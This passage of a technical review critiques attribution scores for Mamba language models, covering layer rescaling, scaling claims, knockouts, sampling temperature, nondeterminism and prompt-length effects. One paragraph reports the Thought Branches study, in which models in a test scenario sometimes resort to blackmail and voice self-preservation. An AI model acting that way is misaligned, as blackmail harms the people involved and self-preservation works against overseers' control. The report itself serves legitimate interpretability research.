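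Multiplying all the scores in a layer by the same factor doesn't change how tokens rank within that layer, but it can change how they rank in an average over layers. Mabrok and Zafari propose this average as a measure of a token's overall significance. Suppose token 1 scores 3 in an early layer and 1 in a late one, while token 2 scores 1 and 2. Token 1 has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5. If the late layer's scores are multiplied by ten, the averages become 6.5 and 10.5, and token 2 ranks first. This matters in practice because the last third of the layers supplies about 70% of the average in Mamba-130M.

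A fairer comparison would measure a token's effect after the output projection and divide it by the size of the residual stream at that depth. This would remove arbitrary differences in scale, but it wouldn't show how much the final output depends on the layer.

### Does influence grow with model size?

Mabrok and Zafari state a scaling law in which the mean score is proportional to the logarithm of the parameter count. They introduce the formula by calling the growth "near-linear" in the parameter count, which would be a different law. Their data cover only two model sizes, which is too few to establish either law.

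The numbers don't fit either law as stated. The larger model has 21.5 times as many parameters, so the score would be 21.5 times as high if it grew linearly, and 16% higher if it were proportional to the logarithm. In another of their experiments, the average score over the five types of prompt rises 76%, from 113 to 199. Adding a constant to the logarithmic formula would make it fit, but the formula could then fit any two values.

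Training data seems to matter as much as size. Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ has the same number of parameters as Mamba-2.8B but was trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. Its average is 283, which is 84 points higher than Mamba-2.8B's, while the 21.5-fold increase in size added 86 points. Mabrok and Zafari attribute the difference between the two 2.8B models to data quality. They may be right, but with only one model per dataset, the difference could also come from the amount of training or from chance variation between training runs.

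The rescaling problem also applies between models, since two models can compute the same function but have different scores. Each model was also scored partly on text it had generated, so the three averages come from different texts. A much better test of the scaling claim would be to score these three models, plus the Mamba models with 370 million, 790 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on one fixed text and include the projection in the score.

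### Blocking information between tokens

Interventions avoid the problem of units because they measure a change in the model's output. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapts an intervention from research on transformers. It uses 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in its main comparison completed correctly.

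1. Choose the source tokens, which can be the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by"), the first token or the last token.
2. In nine consecutive layers, set to zero the implicit attention entries that link the source tokens to the last position.
3. Run the model and record the relative change in the probability of the correct next token.
4. Repeat with the nine-layer window at other depths.

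In the three-token example, blocking token 1 from position 3 removes its contribution of 0.36 and lowers y_3 from 1.56 to 1.20. Token 1 still contributes to y_2, so its content can reach the last position through position 2 in a later layer. Blocking token 3 from its own position removes 1.00 but leaves A_3 at 0.2. The procedure therefore removes a token's content but not its control over the state, much like the methods that freeze the parameters.

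The table summarises how blocking each source affected the probability of the correct token.

| Source blocked | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls, mostly in late-intermediate layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | In later layers, falls and then rises sharply | Same | Falls in early layers |
| Last token | In later layers, falls and then rises sharply | Little effect | Little effect |
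| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Falls |

The result for the subject held across several sizes of each model. It gives Mabrok and Zafari's reading some support, because information that the answer depends on reaches the last position fairly late. But the test covers only transfers to the last position. Early layers could be doing essential work on the subject tokens, such as retrieving facts about Beats Music, and blocking a later transfer wouldn't reveal it.

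When Endy and colleagues blocked information flow from the last token to its own position in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They call this surprising and don't explain it. These layers may normally spread probability over other plausible continuations, or the intervention may put the model in a state it never encounters in ordinary use. In either case, a late layer can have a large effect that works against the correct answer, and the Influence Score is unsigned, so it can't distinguish this from an effect that favors the correct answer.

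Knockout effects are also hard to compare between models of different depths. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in Mamba-130M but only 14% in a 64-layer model, and the intervention harmed the smallest models much more. Endy and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 15 layers and found that wider windows gave larger but less precisely located effects. The overall pattern stayed the same, and with narrower windows the small models' results were closer to those of the large ones. Knockouts used to compare models should therefore block a similar fraction of the layers, not the same number.

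Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's features by how slowly their learned parameters make them decay, then blocked only some of them between the subject and the last token. Blocking the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. Retention therefore seems to matter for recalling facts. This sorting also avoids the rescaling problem, because it uses A and not B, C or the output projection.

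### A bottleneck at layer 20

Mohan and colleagues looked for a layer that restricts the flow of information through Mamba-130M and settled on layer 20, counting from 0 to 23. They used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts that it uses only sparsely, and measured the entropy of the attributions to these parts in each layer. Entropy is higher when more parts share the attribution, and it peaked at layer 20.

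To test individual layers, they then removed a layer's activations and measured how accurately the model predicted the next token. In a second test, they amplified selected activations in a layer and measured accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Layer | Entropy | Accuracy after removal (%) | IFEval accuracy after amplification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.04 (mean of layers 0–18) | 56.5 | 65.0 |
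| 19 | 1.02 | 33.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| 21 | 0.92 | 32.0 | 59.0 |
| 22 | 0.70 (mean of layers 22–23) | 8.0 | 61.0 |
| Unaltered model | n/a | 63.5 | 72.5 |

Layer 20 clearly behaves differently from its neighbours, but "bottleneck" may not be the right word for it. High entropy normally means information is spread out, and Mohan and colleagues equate low entropy with a bottleneck in their conference slides. By that rule, the last two layers would be the bottleneck.

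The results also depend heavily on the measure. The Influence Score is highest in the last third of Mamba-130M, which includes layers 20 and 22, but removing layer 20 raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, while removing layer 22 lowered it by 55.5. A high average for that part of the model is therefore weak evidence that a particular layer helps.

Even two measures from the same paper seem to conflict. Mohan and colleagues report that ablation at layer 20 changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for layers 19 and 21. Yet removing either of those two layers roughly halved the accuracy. The tests may have ablated different things, since the appendix gives the same 813 for the learned constant in the layer's step size.

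For the steering intervention, the researchers divided the layer's activations into 768 components, which they call subspaces, and selected the 668 that varied most with the input. They zeroed these one at a time to see how accuracy changed. They then scaled up the activations, using a factor of 5 for the 435 subspaces whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2% and a factor of 2 for another 155 whose removal made little difference. They chose these factors using general text, where a factor of 5 raised next-token accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%.

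Gains were larger elsewhere, averaging 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. Mamba-130M's accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. The evidence that layer 20 is the right place to intervene is weaker. In the table, amplifying layer 20 only kept IFEval accuracy at the baseline, while amplifying any other layer listed lowered it. The same paper reports that IFEval had the largest gain of any benchmark, at 17.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy in the table.

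Mohan and colleagues argue that layer 20 concentrates information in a fragile way, which would explain why both amplifying and removing parts of it can help. But removing the whole layer also raised accuracy, so the layer may simply do more harm than good on that test. They also retrained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. They didn't test its seven changes separately, so the improvement doesn't establish what was wrong with layer 20.

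The slides place a similar layer at 83% to 90% of the depth in Mamba models of five sizes. Comparing these positions is safer than comparing raw scores, because it uses the scores only to rank layers within each model. The entropy is also calculated from normalised attributions, so any factor common to all of a layer's attributions cancels.

### Learning which components matter

Removing layers one at a time has the same weakness as deleting one of two mentions of a date. If another layer can supply the same fact, the output may not change. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the scores. The method learns one score for each component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, and needs pairs of prompts with different correct answers.

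At each training step, the software picks a random budget k and adds a constant to all the scores, chosen so that their sigmoids sum to k. Each sigmoid is the fraction of a component's normal value to keep, and the rest comes from the component's value on the other prompt. With scores of 2, 0 and -2, the method keeps 71%, 25% and 4% of the three components for a budget of 1, and 96%, 75% and 29% for a budget of 2. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model still ranks the original answer higher. Because the budget varies, training produces a single ranking meant to work for any number of components.

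Only the order of the scores matters, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. If the components were the outputs of whole Mamba layers, rescaling C_t would not change the ranking either, because it leaves each layer's output the same.

On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. When Arora and colleagues compared its rankings with those of weaker gradient-based methods, the rankings differed mainly on MLP blocks rather than attention heads. Agreement between methods can therefore depend on the type of component, which would matter in a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers.

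The four language models in the benchmark were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All are transformers, so the results don't show how well the method would rank recurrent layers. The method should be applicable to Mamba, since it needs only a model that supports gradients and has components whose values can be swapped. But the ranking would describe a whole set of prompt pairs and wouldn't explain a particular output.

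## What does sampling temperature do to the scores?

Mabrok and Zafari computed their layer averages from text sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At another temperature, the models would probably have generated different text, which would have changed the averages. But for a given text, temperature has no effect on A_t, B_t, C_t, the hidden states or the logits. The model computes these from the tokens alone, and the software then divides the logits by the temperature T before drawing the next token.

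Fixed-text scoring computes scores on a stored prompt and continuation, with no new sampling. Temperature then has no effect on the Influence Score, on implicit attention, or on MambaLRP when it starts from a raw logit. Dividing that logit by the temperature T first would multiply every token's MambaLRP score by 1/T and leave the ranking unchanged. The same is true when MambaLRP starts from a difference between two logits.

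### When the target is a log-probability

A log-probability depends on every logit in the vocabulary, not just the chosen token's. If z_j is the logit of entry j and c is the chosen token, then

log p(c) = z_c / T - log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The gradient of the last term is 1/T times the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities p_j at temperature T. This gives

∇ log p(c) = (1/T) (∇z_c - Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

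The probabilities add up to 1, so the bracket equals Σ_j p_j (∇z_c - ∇z_j), a weighted sum of the gradient differences between the chosen token and each alternative. The factor 1/T rescales all scores equally, but the weights p_j also depend on T. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight on alternatives goes to the most likely one, and raising the temperature shifts more of it to the others.

For example, suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and the candidates are Paris, Lyon and Rome, with logits of 3, 2 and 1. The word "capital" raises Paris's logit relative to Lyon's with a slope of 1 and doesn't change it relative to Rome's. The word "France" raises Paris's logit relative to Rome's with a slope of 3 and doesn't change it relative to Lyon's. These are their scores for the log-probability of Paris.

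| Temperature | Probability of Lyon | Probability of Rome | Score of "capital" | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The ranking reverses between temperatures 0.5 and 1.0, although the text and the model stay the same. Top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as needed for their probabilities to add up to p, can change the ranking further. With p = 0.9, Rome drops out at both temperatures, so "France" would score 0 if the target used the truncated probabilities.

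DeltaTrace explains the log-probability of a response, so its results also depend on the temperature and truncation used to compute that log-probability. The simplest solution is to compute it at T = 1 without truncation, whatever settings produced the text.

### One prompt token, two continuations

When the software samples a new continuation for each run, temperature affects the scores by changing how often each continuation appears. For example, a prompt token might score 10 if the model writes continuation A and 4 if it writes continuation B.

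| Probability of A | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The mean falls by about a fifth and the standard deviation more than doubles, but neither text's score has changed. A shift of this size is plausible because, if A and B differ only in a single choice between two tokens, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would lower A's probability from 0.95 to 0.64.

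The Influence Score of a prompt token depends on the continuation because it includes the token's effects on all later outputs. In the three-token example, the scores were 2.08, 1.20 and 1.00. Suppose the model now samples a fourth token, with C_4 = 1.

| | Sampled token has A_4 = 0.9 | Sampled token has A_4 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Token 2 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Token 3 | 1.90 | 1.20 |

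A single sampled token determines whether token 2 or token 3 ranks higher. Scores for the logit of the first generated token don't have this problem, because the model computes that logit before it samples anything.

### The temperature experiment

Mabrok and Zafari tested how temperature affects the Influence Score in three Mamba models. The prompt they list is "The capital of France is". They generated up to 30 new tokens at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, with top-p set to 0.9 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens already in the text less likely. They averaged the score over the prompt and new tokens, then calculated the rank correlation between temperature and score. The p-values in the table are exact for five points without ties.

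| Model | Rank correlation | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ | -0.3 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the score is "largely insensitive to sampling stochasticity". The correlations can't show this, because a rank correlation measures whether scores tend to rise or fall with temperature, not how much they vary. Mean scores of 200, 500, 300, 100 and 400 at the five temperatures would give a correlation of 0, despite a fivefold range. Conversely, the correlation would be 1 for scores of 100.0, 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 and 100.4, even though temperature barely changes them.

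The correlations don't rule out a trend either. Five values can be ordered in 120 ways, and 28 of those give a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction. Only a perfect ordering would bring p below 0.05, so the experiment had little chance of detecting anything weaker.

Mabrok and Zafari also write that larger models show a mild positive correlation with temperature. Only Mamba-2.8B supports this, since the SlimPJ model is the same size and has a negative correlation. If temperature had no effect on any of the three models, there would be a 55% chance of at least one correlation as far from zero as Mamba-2.8B's, assuming the models' results are independent.

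The average itself is also a poor measure of what happens to the prompt. If each word of the prompt is one token, a full run has 35 scored positions, and the model sampled 30 of them. About 86% of the average therefore comes from tokens that can differ between runs. Two prompt tokens could even swap ranks without moving the average. (Runs that stop early would add another difference, because the average depends on the length of the text.)

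The most important missing result is the spread between repeated samples at the same temperature. Mabrok and Zafari list the standard deviation and coefficient of variation among the statistics for each condition in their methods section, but they report only correlations for this experiment, and its figure covers only the SlimPJ model. Without the spread, readers can't tell whether scores differ more between two temperatures than between two runs at the same temperature.

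The low-temperature runs may also have involved very little sampling. With top-p at 0.9, any token with a probability of 0.9 or more is always chosen. In the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, Paris reaches 0.96 at a temperature of 0.3. A prompt with such an obvious answer is a weak test of sensitivity to sampling, at least for the first new token.

### Separating prompts, temperatures and repeated samples

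A better experiment would use several prompts, run each at every temperature, and repeat each combination with different random seeds. Each score is then the sum of the overall mean, a prompt effect, a temperature effect, an effect specific to that prompt at that temperature, and the variation between repeated samples.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a fuller version of this model to language model evaluations. It treats prompt wordings as random draws from a larger set, because the conclusions should hold for other wordings too, and temperature as fixed, like the dose of a drug. For attribution, this means reporting how the score differs between temperatures 0.3 and 1.5 instead of pooling them into one noise estimate.

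At one temperature, the calculation for a balanced design has three steps.

1. For each prompt, calculate the variance between its repeated samples, then average over prompts. Suppose this gives 8.6, the variance in the example with continuations A and B when A has a probability of 0.60.
2. Average the samples for each prompt and calculate the variance between these averages. Suppose there are five samples per prompt and the result is 5.0.
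3. Subtract the part that sampling alone would produce, which is 8.6 / 5 = 1.7. The remaining 3.3 is the estimated variance between prompts at this temperature.

Repeating the measurement at several temperatures shows whether the sampling variance grows with temperature. It also shows which differences between prompts hold at all of those temperatures and which appear only at some.

The first step requires more than one sample per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in their prompts, uses only one run per item and perturbation, so its component for variation within an item also includes any variation between runs.

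*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from sampling and from wording separately. It calculates one standard deviation from ten seeds with a single wording, and another from 30 wordings at temperature 0. This method takes little compute and is easy to copy. But it measures sampling noise for only one wording, so it would miss a prompt that is much less stable than the others.

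How much of the variance comes from prompts and how much from repeated sampling depends heavily on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) collected 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts. For the originality of the answers, prompts explained 36% of the variance and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% and sampling 34%. Because the same answers gave such different splits, an attribution study can't assume either one. It has to estimate its own, and possibly a separate one for each attribution method.

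Estimating sampling noise requires repeated samples, but they are often an inefficient way to make an average more precise. In Messing's test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spreading the same number of calls over more questions and wordings. Attribution scores may behave differently, particularly at high temperatures.

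Many effect sizes divide a difference by the standard deviation between samples, which can make the same difference look larger at a lower temperature. In the example with A and B, a difference of 1 point between two conditions is 0.34 standard deviations when A has a probability of 0.60, but 0.77 at the lower temperature, where A has a probability of 0.95. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found this problem in simulated survey answers. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4 and one reached 21.6, whereas none in the large human replication project used for comparison exceeded 2. It is safer to report the raw difference next to the standard deviation at each temperature.

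Comparing temperatures doesn't always require new samples. The log-probability of a stored continuation is easy to recompute at another temperature, so its score can be weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose ten samples contain A six times and B four times. If the new temperature raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.95, each A gets a weight of 1.58 and each B a weight of 0.125, and the weighted mean is 9.7, the correct value. This works only for continuations that the original settings could produce, and for long texts a few samples may get nearly all the weight.

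### Attribution by resampling

Fixed-text scoring shows how a token affects one continuation. Measuring how the token affects everything the model might write requires scoring more continuations.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use sampling only to choose a response. With top-p sampling, they prompt the model 500 times and keep the most frequent answer. They then make the model reread that answer and record its log-probabilities. A prompt token's score is

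log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the response's probability averaged over every possible replacement for the token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each replacement fits the prompt on both sides of the gap. If the response has a probability of 0.60 with the full prompt and 0.15 with the token unknown, the score is log 4 = 1.39. A negative score means that the response is more likely with the token unknown.

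Keeping the most frequent answer makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it can hide the effect of temperature. In the example above, A is the more frequent continuation at both 0.95 and 0.60. The token would score 10 in both cases, and the result would omit the growing share of texts in which it scores 4.

A more thorough approach is to sample many continuations and compare their outcomes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample isn't enough to establish what caused a reasoning model's answer. To measure the importance of one sentence in the intermediate steps the model writes before answering, they cut the text just before that sentence and generate 100 new continuations at a temperature of 0.7. They keep the continuations in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, and compare their final outcomes with those that follow the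 original sentence.

A removed idea often comes back later in other words, so Macar and colleagues also measured the effect when the idea stayed absent from the rest of the text. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, all types of sentence looked about equally important without this condition. When it was applied, sentences that planned the next move stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

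Another of their experiments shows that fixed-text scoring can miss part of an input's effect. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had therefore acted partly through the text it led the model to write. A fixed-text score for the final answer could be high for those sentences and very low for the hint. A recurrent model could behave the same way.

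Resampling also causes trouble for methods whose scores should add up to a total, such as Shapley values. These average a token's effect over all possible sets of the other tokens. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP* that the calculation uses the output for each intermediate set once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel if both uses share one sampled output, but they may not if each use draws a new one. With two tokens, for example, the sum of the scores is off by 0.1 if the output for token 1 alone is 0.6 on one draw and 0.4 on the other.

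Storing and reusing the outputs makes the scores add up, but they still depend on which outputs were sampled. A second run with an empty store could give quite different scores that also add up exactly. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this approach to value product reviews by their contribution to a summary from GPT-4o. It generates one summary for each of the 255 combinations of eight reviews, averages four ratings of each summary, and keeps these values fixed when comparing methods.

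Of the attribution experiments in this section, only Mabrok and Zafari's used recurrent models. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight transformers, and Macar and colleagues also used transformers. Both of these groups' methods should work on Mamba without changes, because they don't depend on attention and need only a model that can assign probabilities to a text or continue it from a chosen point.

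### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but Messing points out that the model's uncertainty remains. If two continuations have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, greedy decoding shows only one of them, and repeating the run gives a standard deviation of 0. That 0 is a result of the decoding rule and doesn't measure how the token would score in the other continuation.

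Greedy runs can also differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Software that serves many users processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting differences in the last digits can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. The continuation may then be completely different, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates with a model that picks "butter" instead of "eggs".

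*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the outputs of greedy decoding differed across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation in the top token's probability. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which such infrastructure differences gave standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature 0.

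When the text is fixed, rounding should usually change the attribution scores only slightly and reorder tokens that were almost tied. If the model generates the text again, rounding can change a token, and one changed token can move a score from 10 to 4. Saving the exact tokens of the continuation, as well as the prompt and the seed, prevents this larger change.

Rounding affects recurrent models too, although these results don't show how often it changes their output. Mamba may have an additional source of rounding differences, because it can process a whole text with a parallel scan but generates one token at a time. The two procedures combine the same numbers in a different order, so they can produce slightly different states for the same text. How long the difference lasts depends on A_t, as it does for a token's content. Scoring one saved text in both modes would show how much of the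 variation in a set of scores comes from arithmetic alone.

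## How do prompt type, position and small edits change the scores?

Saving the continuation removes the effect of sampling, but rewording the prompt can still change the scores. Mabrok and Zafari tested this on their three Mamba models in four experiments, which compared types of prompt, content words with function words, positions of the key information, and small edits such as typos. Each category had ten runs, in which the model generated up to 20, 30 or 40 new tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Each run's result was the mean Influence Score over the prompt and the new tokens.

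A summary figure for Mamba-2.8B lists 195 runs across all six experiments, which equals ten for each of the 19 categories outside the temperature experiment plus one for each of the five temperatures. Each prompt therefore seems to have had only one run, so the scores mix the effect of the prompt with chance differences between continuations.

### Five types of prompt

The table gives the mean score for each prompt type. The paper prints two of the ten prompts of each type, and the length column is the average length of those two, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token.

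| Prompt type | Prompt length | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 13.5 | 127 | 214 | 292 |
| Technical | 9.5 | 116 | 194 | 279 |
| Creative | 8.0 | 112 | 205 | 300 |
| Factual | 8.0 | 112 | 193 | 271 |
| Ambiguous | 4.5 | 100 | 190 | 273 |
| Highest / lowest | | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.11 |

Mabrok and Zafari write in their results that influence increased systematically with reasoning complexity. But in their discussion, they call these scores "remarkably stable" and describe Mamba as a "stable generalist" that does about the same amount of processing for every kind of task.

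Each reading has some support. Reasoning prompts ranked first in two models and second in the other. But creative prompts, also described as consistently among the highest, only tied for third in Mamba-130M. The case for stability is based on the ratios of 1.13 and 1.11, and the discussion omits the smallest model's ratio of 1.27.

Both readings could be right if the differences are small but repeatable. Checking this requires the spread between runs, but the table gives only means. For example, the 24-point gap between reasoning and ambiguous prompts in Mamba-2.8B is more than five standard errors, and almost certainly real, if runs of the same type have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation is 30, the gap is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance.

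### Longer texts have higher averages

The Influence Score favours tokens with more text after them, so its average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose A_t is a constant a, and B_t and C_t equal 1. A token that can affect n outputs, including its own, scores

1 + a + a² + ... + a^(n-1) = (1 - a^n) / (1 - a)

Averaging this over a text of L tokens gives

mean = [1 - a (1 - a^L) / (L (1 - a))] / (1 - a)

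which rises with L. The prompt "The chemical formula for water is" has about 6 tokens, and "If all humans are mortal, and Socrates is human, then" has about 12. With 40 new tokens each, the texts have 46 and 52 tokens.

| Decay a | Mean, 46 tokens | Mean, 52 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.06 | 8.28 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 20.33 | 22.51 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 23.50 | 26.50 | 12.8% |

With slow decay, six extra tokens raise the average by about as much as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring prompt types in the two larger models. In Mamba-130M, the five types rank in the same order by score as by length, with creative and factual prompts tied on both.

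Length can't fully explain the scores, though. Even without any decay, the difference in length between the reasoning and ambiguous prompts would raise the mean by only 20%, compared with the 27% observed. In the larger models, creative prompts also score higher than their length would predict. The similar pattern in all three models isn't strong evidence for an effect of reasoning, because all three received the same prompts, with the same differences in length. Cutting all the texts to the same number of tokens before scoring would remove those differences.

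### Content and function words

Content words, such as nouns and main verbs, carry most of a sentence's meaning, while function words, such as "the" and "of", mainly carry its grammar. Mabrok and Zafari say in their abstract that Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ was the only model in which content words ranked higher than function words. In their results section, they say that content tokens scored higher in all three models, by 15% to 20% in the SlimPJ model. These statements contradict each other, and the text gives no figures for the other two models that would show which is correct.

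The design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about words, because the categories are types of prompt: content-heavy (such as the start of a sentence about quantum mechanics), function-heavy ("The of the and for the in the to the") and mixed. If the result is the mean over the whole text, as in the other experiments, the model generated about 85% of the tokens in it, and these include both kinds of word. The function-heavy example isn't a sentence, so its continuation is probably unusual too. Length doesn't explain the SlimPJ result, because the printed function-heavy prompts are longer, which should raise their scores. A better test would compare content and function words at similar positions within the same text.

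Grammar seems to affect the recurrence in a more complicated way. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) measured the step size Δ_t in Mamba-130M for the 10,245 words of ten English stories. In many layers, the step was larger at the start of a sentence and smaller further into it. Most layers also had larger steps where a long phrase ended or a new one began. A larger step writes more of the current token into the state and clears more of what was already there, so the first word of a sentence could score highly while lowering the scores of the words before it.

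These patterns also vary between layers. Yamamoto and colleagues tested how well each layer's step sizes predicted how long people spent reading each word. In Mamba-130M, two of the 24 layers explained 14% and 18% of the variation in reading time, and none of the others explained more than 8%. Averaging over all layers could therefore hide a difference between words that is clear in a few layers.

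Mamba also does not always retain the words that carry the most meaning. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from the hidden state of an unmodified Mamba model, then counted which tokens were missing from the reconstruction. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, which avoids the length problem described above. In news texts of 256 tokens, numbers were the part of speech most often lost, with omission rates of 50.8% for the 130-million-parameter model and 22.7% for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Mamba also tended to lose names of organisations, and the token types it lost were often rare in its training data.

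When a number is missing, the decoder may have failed to read it from a state that still held it. A token can also strongly influence the next few outputs before it fades. Still, a number is often what the user wants from a document, so the result makes it unlikely that a single ranking of content words over function words describes Mamba's memory well.

### Where the key information stands

To test position, Mabrok and Zafari wrote prompts with the critical information at the front, at the back or spread throughout. In all three models, the mean score was highest when the critical information was at the back and lowest when it was at the front. For the SlimPJ model, these means were 282 and 254, a difference of 11%. They conclude that tokens at the end of the prompt influence the next token most, and advise users to put critical instructions there.

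The means don't show this, because they are taken over the whole text and don't identify which tokens scored highly. The prompts also differ in length. As printed, the two front-critical examples average 6.5 words and the two back-critical examples average 11. With 30 new tokens, the difference in length alone would raise the mean by about 10% if a = 0.99, or 3% if a = 0.9. Moving the same sentence from the front of a prompt to the back would keep the length constant, and scoring that sentence's tokens separately would show whether their influence changed.

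The same experiment seems to give the opposite result when it compares prompt tokens with generated ones. On average, generated tokens scored 0.75 to 0.97 times as high as prompt tokens. The score would produce such a ratio even if every token were identical, because generated tokens come later and have fewer outputs left to affect. With a prompt of 10 tokens and 30 new ones, the ratio would be 0.97 for a = 0.5 and 0.73 for a = 0.9, close to the reported range. Mabrok and Zafari instead interpret the ratio as the model treating the user's prompt as the main driver of the output.

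These ratios therefore don't show that the prompt matters more, and they aren't evidence against a recency bias in the model's behaviour. Supporting the paper's claim of a strong recency bias would require scores for a single output.

The ratios also help to estimate how much length mattered in these experiments. With a = 0.99, the ratio would have been 0.47, well below any reported value, so the data better fit a typical decay of 0.9 or faster. The length effect for six tokens was therefore probably nearer 3% than 11%. At a = 0.9, the difference in length would make the mean for reasoning prompts only about 4% higher than for ambiguous ones, but the observed gap in Mamba-130M was 27%. The rest could come from the content of the prompts or from chance. This estimate is rough because a real model has many different decay rates.

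Tests of recall are more useful for deciding where to put an instruction. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked for one. They tested each position with 50 different lists. Accuracy was highest for facts near the beginning and the end, and lowest in the middle. Using the same verb in every fact made the dip in the middle deeper. They also checked the findings on a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters.

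To find out why early facts survived, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels with long memory. They multiplied A_t over the whole list and selected channels in which more than 70% of the state entries kept at least 0.7 of their initial value. In the three layers with the most such channels, they then set A_t to zero in those channels at the first fact. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply, while zeroing A_t in an equal number of random channels had little effect. A small set of channels seems to carry early information, and an average over all channels would give them little weight.

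The last position easily loses its advantage. When the researchers inserted random tokens between the list and the question, recall fell at every position, especially for the most recent facts. Putting an instruction at the end of a prompt is therefore reasonable, but the beginning may work nearly as well, and an instruction followed by irrelevant text is no longer in the favoured position.

The evidence on position is partly inconsistent. Hossain and colleagues write that their reconstructions omitted tokens at the beginning of a text up to six times as often as tokens at the end, but according to the caption of the figure they cite, later positions had more errors. Both could be true if the errors in the figure are mismatches at each position, since one omitted token can shift everything after it. Wang and colleagues' image test also showed a recency effect, but not the advantage for early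 items that Airlangga and colleagues found.

### Typos, synonyms and reordering

For the edit experiment, Mabrok and Zafari compared original prompts with four edited versions. Their printed example starts from "The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong":

| Edit | Change to the original |
|---|---|
| Articles removed | Both uses of "the" dropped |
| Typos | "on" becomes "om", and "was" becomes "iz" |
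| Synonym | "man" becomes "person" |
| Reordered | "Neil Armstrong moon was on the The first man" |

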